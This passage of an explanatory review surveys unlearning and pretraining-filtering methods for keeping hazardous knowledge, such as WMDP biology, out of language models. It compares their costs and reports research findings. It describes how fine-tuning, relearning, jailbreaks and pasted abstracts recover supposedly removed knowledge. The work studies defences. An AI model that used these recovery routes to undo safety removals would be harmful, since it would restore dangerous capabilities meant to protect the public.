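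Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for this. Their definition of removal uses facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

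I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ predictably.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test approximates it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't reveal one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
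3. Train the edited model again on some of the facts.
4. Ask about the others.

The extra training can't teach the model the facts tested in the last step, because they don't follow from the ones used for training. If the model answers questions about them correctly, the facts must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger checked this assumption with random birthdays. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after training on the rest.

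They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, mainly to Llama 3 8B. The facts included dates, general knowledge and a subset of WMDP. They then calculated:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the model had learned in ordinary training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to both accuracies, but most of it did survive. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the knowledge remained. RMU left the dates recoverable even when it was applied strongly enough to ruin the model's general knowledge.

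The result was different for birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35% after unlearning by gradient difference or by training on false answers, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. This is another reason to distrust tests that insert invented facts and then remove them, such as TOFU.

The test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different way, because recovering some wouldn't help recover the rest. It also can't assess an ability such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces, so Deeb and Roger dropped the WMDP questions that test skills.

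### A small part of the forget set is enough

RMU's standard recipe uses only the first 600 of the about 25,000 articles available for the forget set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that RMU needs far fewer. With a random 5% of the biology forget set, RMU lowered Zephyr's WMDP score almost as much as with the whole set, and MMLU scores were no worse. Smaller subsets required more passes over the text. RMU needed more than 70 with 1% of the set, compared with one for the full set. They also found that small subsets worked almost as well as the full set with NPO, and on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books.

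A handful of articles can't contain the answers to all the questions that the model then fails, so the edit must act on something the articles and questions share. Pal and colleagues attribute much of the effect to keywords, since words extracted from the forget set produced much of the unlearning without the rest of the text. Similarly, a model that failed thousands of questions about bread after training on ten recipes would most likely have learned to malfunction at words like "dough".

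Some of this generalization is desirable, because a developer who wants to remove a field of knowledge can't list everything in it. But an edit that responds to vocabulary will also affect harmless texts that use the same words, which would explain the damage to introductory virology. It may also leave the underlying facts in the model. Pal and colleagues found that models trained on the small subsets resisted jailbreaks as well as the others, but may be more vulnerable to relearning.

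### Editing what is specific to the target

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) propose an explanation for why relearning works so well and a method that resists it much better. They looked for the directions along which a model's activations vary most when it reads the forget set. On the biology questions, the strongest directions corresponded to broad topic words and to very common words such as "the". In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text.

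The older methods make many of their changes in these shared directions. Of the changes within the analysed directions, 33–41% were in the top 50 directions for the older methods, compared with 34% for simulated relearning. The edits therefore damage the model's performance on ordinary text, and further training on related text easily reverses them.

RepSelect calculates an ordinary gradient-ascent update and then weakens its strongest directions. For each of the top 512 directions in a weight matrix:

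new component = old component × (smallest strength among the 512 / strength of this direction)

Suppose one direction responds to any text about dough and has a strength of 10, while another responds only to the secret recipe and has a strength of 1. If an update has components of 6 and 2 along these directions, dividing each by its direction's strength gives 0.6 and 2. The dough direction's share of the total falls from 75% to 23%. The method does this for the inputs and outputs of each matrix, then changes the weights once.

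Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on five datasets, including WMDP biology and computer security, and on three models. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on ordinary text had changed by a small fixed amount. They then trained the models further on related material that excluded the test questions, and measured the probability of the right answers. RepSelect had reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method in every combination of model and dataset. On the biology questions, the average probability per token in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.017 after removal and rose to at most 0.033 during the further training. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1–2% of the original.

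The models also answered the biology questions after reading a few related examples in the prompt:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 16.3% |
| NPO | 51.1% | 11.1% |
| RMU | 29.4% | 7.3% |
| RepSelect | 0.1% | 0.0% |

These figures aren't comparable with ELM's. The unedited Qwen model scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring must work differently. The limit on damage was also strict. In the comparison by Gandikota and colleagues, RMU had lowered Llama 3 8B's general knowledge score by more than 7 points.

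RepSelect is good evidence that removal after training doesn't have to be as shallow as Deeb and Roger found, but its target was fairly small. The biology experiment covered 189 questions with short answers, from the same filtered collection that leaves out skills, and the forget set contained paraphrases of every fact tested. Removing knowledge of a whole field would be much harder than removing a few hundred listed facts.

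### The same concepts in medicine and harm

Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker is dual-use. A programmer has to understand vulnerabilities to avoid writing them, and a doctor has to understand how a disease spreads to contain it. A developer therefore can't remove this knowledge from a model for attackers only. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn hazardous chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

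A developer can either give up the harmless uses of a concept along with the harmful ones, or try to change how the model uses the concept in different contexts. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests the second option. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts about 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity, encryption and automation. In each pair, one text uses the concept harmfully and the other uses it constructively.

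The researchers first fine-tuned models on both kinds of text and then unlearned the harmful ones. A model judge, GPT-5.4, scored the answers to harmful requests for harmfulness and the answers to benign requests for helpfulness. Separation is the second score minus the first. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
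| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on benign texts and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on benign texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the retrained baseline. RMU kept most of the helpfulness but left the model more harmful than before any fine-tuning. Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers and most of the useful ones. RMU did better on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, with a separation of 0.53. Results also varied by concept. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

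The baseline's high score doesn't prove that a model can contain the benign half of a concept without the harmful half. The baseline started as a chat model that already rarely gave harmful answers, and the test measures what a model writes, not what it could work out. Training on refusals, which removes no knowledge, also separated the two uses better than any unlearning method did. ConceptGuard is therefore a better measure of whether harmless uses survive than of whether harmful knowledge is gone.

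The methods may have done better than they would against ordinary training, because the model learned the harmful texts in a short round of fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger's results suggest is easier to undo. Tuning the settings for each method, which Kale and Harris didn't do, might have improved the results. The benchmark excludes inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it covers fraud and disinformation better than weapons.

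### The case for removing narrow facts

If most of a field is useful, it makes sense to remove only the few facts that an attacker needs and a doctor or teacher doesn't. It is easier to test whether a short list of facts is gone than a whole field, and RepSelect shows that such a removal can be done with little loss of general knowledge. It works best for facts that are rare and can't be derived from anything else, like the combination to a safe.

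One objection is that a list of facts to remove would itself be dangerous, and experts would probably miss some items. In Li and colleagues' experiment, unlearning from less sensitive material also lowered accuracy on the 122 withheld questions. This suggests a partial answer to the objection, although an edit that affects unlisted facts is no longer narrow.

A more serious objection is that a model may be able to deduce the removed knowledge from the facts that remain. A model that reasons well will deduce more of what those facts imply.

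The evidence on how much removed knowledge a model can recover by reasoning is indirect. Calderon and colleagues' results on Wikipedia facts suggest that reasoning is better at finding hidden facts than at replacing absent ones. However, they tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. The steps of a procedure often follow from general principles, so reasoning may replace missing steps much more often than missing facts.

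The WMDP experiments don't show whether a model can work out removed knowledge by reasoning. Li and colleagues scored the model's most probable option letter without letting it reason first, and the tests by Deeb and Roger and by Sondej and colleagues excluded questions about skills. Researchers could test this harmlessly by removing one step of a baking method from a strong reasoning model and then asking it to plan the whole bake. They should give the same task to a baseline model that never learned the step. If the baseline also worked out the missing step, even perfect removal would achieve little.

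### The case for removing whole fields

Removing an entire field of knowledge also removes the related facts a model could use to work out a missing step. The developer doesn't need a complete list of dangerous facts, and a user can't get around the removal by asking about a related fact.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) specify only what the model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics. They have the model generate varied text and train it to predict that text no better than chance, while also training it normally on the field to be kept. When an input produces nearly random predictions, the system returns a fixed refusal.

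In the medical version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the success rate of jailbreak prompts fell from 29.2% to 0.3% on one set and from 26.6% to 0.2% on another. Average accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 50.6% to 47.5%. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, which is no better than guessing. These losses may be acceptable in a hospital's medical assistant, but not in a general one.

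Even this removal doesn't solve the dual-use problem. The model kept some of its ability to answer questions it represents as similar to medicine, such as ordinary questions about health and biology. Most of the harmful prompts in the test were far from medicine in the model's representations, so the test barely measured the effect on harmful medical questions. The removal was also easy to undo. After the researchers trained an edited model on a small amount of ordinary instruction data, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time.

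The main objection to removing a whole field of knowledge is that it harms the people who protect others. Li and colleagues accept that losing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Removing a whole field is then more reasonable, because the people who need the knowledge most can still get it. The company serving the models must verify who its users are and keep the original secure. The arrangement works only while the company controls access to both models. If it publishes the unlearned model's weights, anyone can try to restore what it removed.

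## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

A developer can try to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge instead of removing it after training. If the bakery trains its own model, it can leave the recipe card out of the training data, which is called document filtering. This removes only the filtered documents, so the model can still learn a fact if any remaining text states or implies it.

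Selective gradient masking keeps the hazardous documents in the training data but steers what the model learns from them into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. It targets a subject more than particular texts. Active suppression leaves the documents out of the ordinary training data and, at regular intervals, trains the model to predict them badly. It targets the wording of those documents, and the developer hopes this will make the whole subject harder to learn.

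### Deleting whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents about the unwanted topics. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter summary of the project, puts the list at about 6,000 terms.
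2. A program searches every training document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents pass.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the others and discards those it scores as hazardous.

Because the classifier processes so few documents, it used less than 1% as much computing power as training. For one model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a short final phase. For another model, they added the classifier in the final phase only, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

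WMDP's biology questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that showed no options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, and the filtered models scored at chance there. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, scrambles a finished model's activations for harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

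The main advantage of filtering was durability. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens about the unwanted topics, the filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps of the attack, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting good training text would be harder for an attacker than finding the computing power.

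*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) supports that view. When viral proteins were removed from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, so an attacker who already has the missing data can undo this kind of filtering for about $80, even in the largest models tested. This matters because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

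Filtering can also have only a small effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. When the researchers added a second check, using the classifier that did best on invented test documents, the model's WMDP score rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the invented ones. They didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

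### When the prompt supplies the information

A model whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous information may still be able to use that information if a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but, like the unfiltered model, did well when the prompt included the right one.

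Circuit breaking did better here because it impaired both the model's recall and its ability to use the abstract. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is less convincing for procedures than for isolated facts, because a novice who finds the right paper may still need help understanding it, and a filtered model may be able to explain it. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness of filtering by connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers only for approved users.

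### Deleting passages inside documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents works poorly when unwanted facts are scattered through otherwise harmless documents. If a travel article about the bakery's town mentions the secret ingredient once, the developer has to keep that sentence or lose the article. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

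They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them, much as with the goldfish loss. In the other, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the input.

With the placeholder, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The gap grew with model size. Answering questions is a fairer test than predicting text, because the method directly changes which tokens a model learns to predict. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

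Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, the token-filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one did. This counts against the worry that a filtered model would know too little about a subject to recognize and refuse dangerous questions about it.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Both kinds of filtering depend on finding the unwanted text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed selective gradient masking for cases where some of the labels are wrong or missing. It has four steps:

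1. Reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. The experiments used one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 or 4,096 neurons.
2. Sort the training documents into unwanted, harmless and uncertain.
3. Train the model on all of them, but restrict which weights it uses and changes, as the table shows.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

| Document | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that change |
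|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | On | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | Off | Only the others |
| Uncertain | On | All |

Turning off the reserved weights for harmless documents prepares the model for the last step, because it learns to predict ordinary text without them.

The method tolerates mistakes because of how it treats uncertain documents. Suppose the bakery wants to remove breadmaking, and a page about sourdough has no label. Once the model relies on the reserved weights to predict text about bread, the page should mainly change those weights too. Deleting them then removes most of what the model learned from the page. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When they turned off all the restrictions in a trained model, unwanted text still changed the reserved weights much more than harmless text did. However, the two kinds of text differed less in how much they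 changed the other weights, so this may not be the full explanation.

They tested the effect of wrong labels by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. With document filtering it would be 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from anything the filter misses. The masked model was slightly worse at English than a filtered one, so masking is the better choice only when the labels are unreliable.

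A second experiment used the naturally occurring errors in Wikipedia's topic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking to a weak filter, which deleted the biology articles, and to a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of ability in other subjects, the masked model was the worst at biology. It also did better in the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, which was trained without articles on them.

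The researchers then trained each model on biology until it matched the unfiltered one:

| Method | Biology text needed, in tokens |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked and filtered models had to relearn much of the subject. Masking was no more durable than strict filtering. Some of its durability may also come from the masked model being slightly weaker overall, because that model eventually relearned much like a weakly filtered model with the same general ability.

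These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so the results show only how well they predict text. The masking can work in larger models. Boglioni and colleagues used it in a 7-billion-parameter model with little change in general ability. But they were confining a few personal details in an existing model, which is easier than confining a whole field from the start of training.

### Suppressing the subject during training

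In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added suppression to document filtering. They too used medicine as the unwanted subject, in models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank the training documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%.

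Gradient ascent usually damages a finished model badly. It did much less harm here, possibly because the ordinary training between ascent steps maintained the model's other abilities. Six alternative objectives gave worse trade-offs in the smallest model.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database. They counted how many tokens it needed before it predicted other PubMed papers as well as a model trained without any filtering. The table gives these counts in millions:

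| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression more than doubled the number of tokens needed to catch up at every model size, and at the largest size it required about 20 times as many as filtering alone. But every model did catch up, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's original training data.

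The figures for document filtering are surprisingly low. A model can't learn much medicine from 100,000 tokens, so most of that improvement probably came from learning how PubMed papers are written. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages and hadn't learned that style. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for both the original training and the fine-tuning, and their filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million tokens.

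Medical questions are therefore a better test of the knowledge itself. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point where they caught up on PubMed. The suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone, so suppression had made medical knowledge harder to acquire than document filtering did. By the end, however, they did no worse than the token-filtered models, so suppression's advantage over token filtering was temporary.

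Optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, keep running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When both used the same averages in the 224-million-parameter model, its loss on medical text rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, which made the suppression look much stronger. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the model's performance on biology suffered far more. A high loss on unwanted text is therefore a poor guide to how long the suppression will last.

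### What the methods miss and what they cost

| Method | Unwanted documents without a label | Facts scattered through harmless documents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The model learns from them normally | They stay, unless the whole document goes | Lost harmless documents |
| Token filtering | The same for any passage the classifier misses | The classifier can remove them individually | Labelling every token |
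| Masking | Little leaks through, at least in small models | Some of what they teach goes with the reserved weights | Slower training |
| Suppression | It helps only if its effect spreads to them | It helps only if its effect spreads to them | Damage to neighbouring subjects |

The more cautious a developer is when filtering documents, the more harmless ones the filter removes. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it removed were hazardous. Masking avoids discarding harmless documents, but the Wikipedia model needed 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. In the largest suppressed model, performance on biology questions fell more than with document filtering but less than with token filtering. False alarms also do more harm with suppression, because the model can be trained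 against a harmless document instead of just not learning from it.

Knowledge that a model can infer from neighbouring fields is a problem for all of these methods. A model that deduces the loaf's oven temperature from similar loaves uses ordinary knowledge of baking, which the developer wants to keep. Strict filtering of Wikipedia reduced this overlap by deleting material on medicine and chemistry, but that also removed useful knowledge. Suppression might help a little, since it penalizes predictions of the unwanted text no matter what knowledge they come from. None of the experiments tested whether a strong reasoning model could work out information it had never read.

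Changing the decision later can also be expensive, because a developer who filtered out too much has to add the missing text in further training. This may work less well than including it from the start. Masking avoids the problem because one training run produces both a model with knowledge of the subject and, after the deletion, a model without it.

### What developers disclose

Companies that build leading models say little about how they filter hazardous knowledge from their training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" and doesn't specify what the classification removes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mentions a filtering pipeline meant in part to reduce personal information. Earlier in the year, OpenAI wrote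 that for GPT-5.6 it also used safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. None of these descriptions mentions weapons.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). More careful filtering makes sense for such a model because the company can't monitor its use or block its answers after release.

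O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the companies avoid giving such details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. The descriptions from 2026 don't provide these details either.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, despite any filtering of its training data, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, with additional safeguards that block dangerous requests. The knowledge is still in the weights, so in this case the public's protection depends mainly on suppressing outputs.
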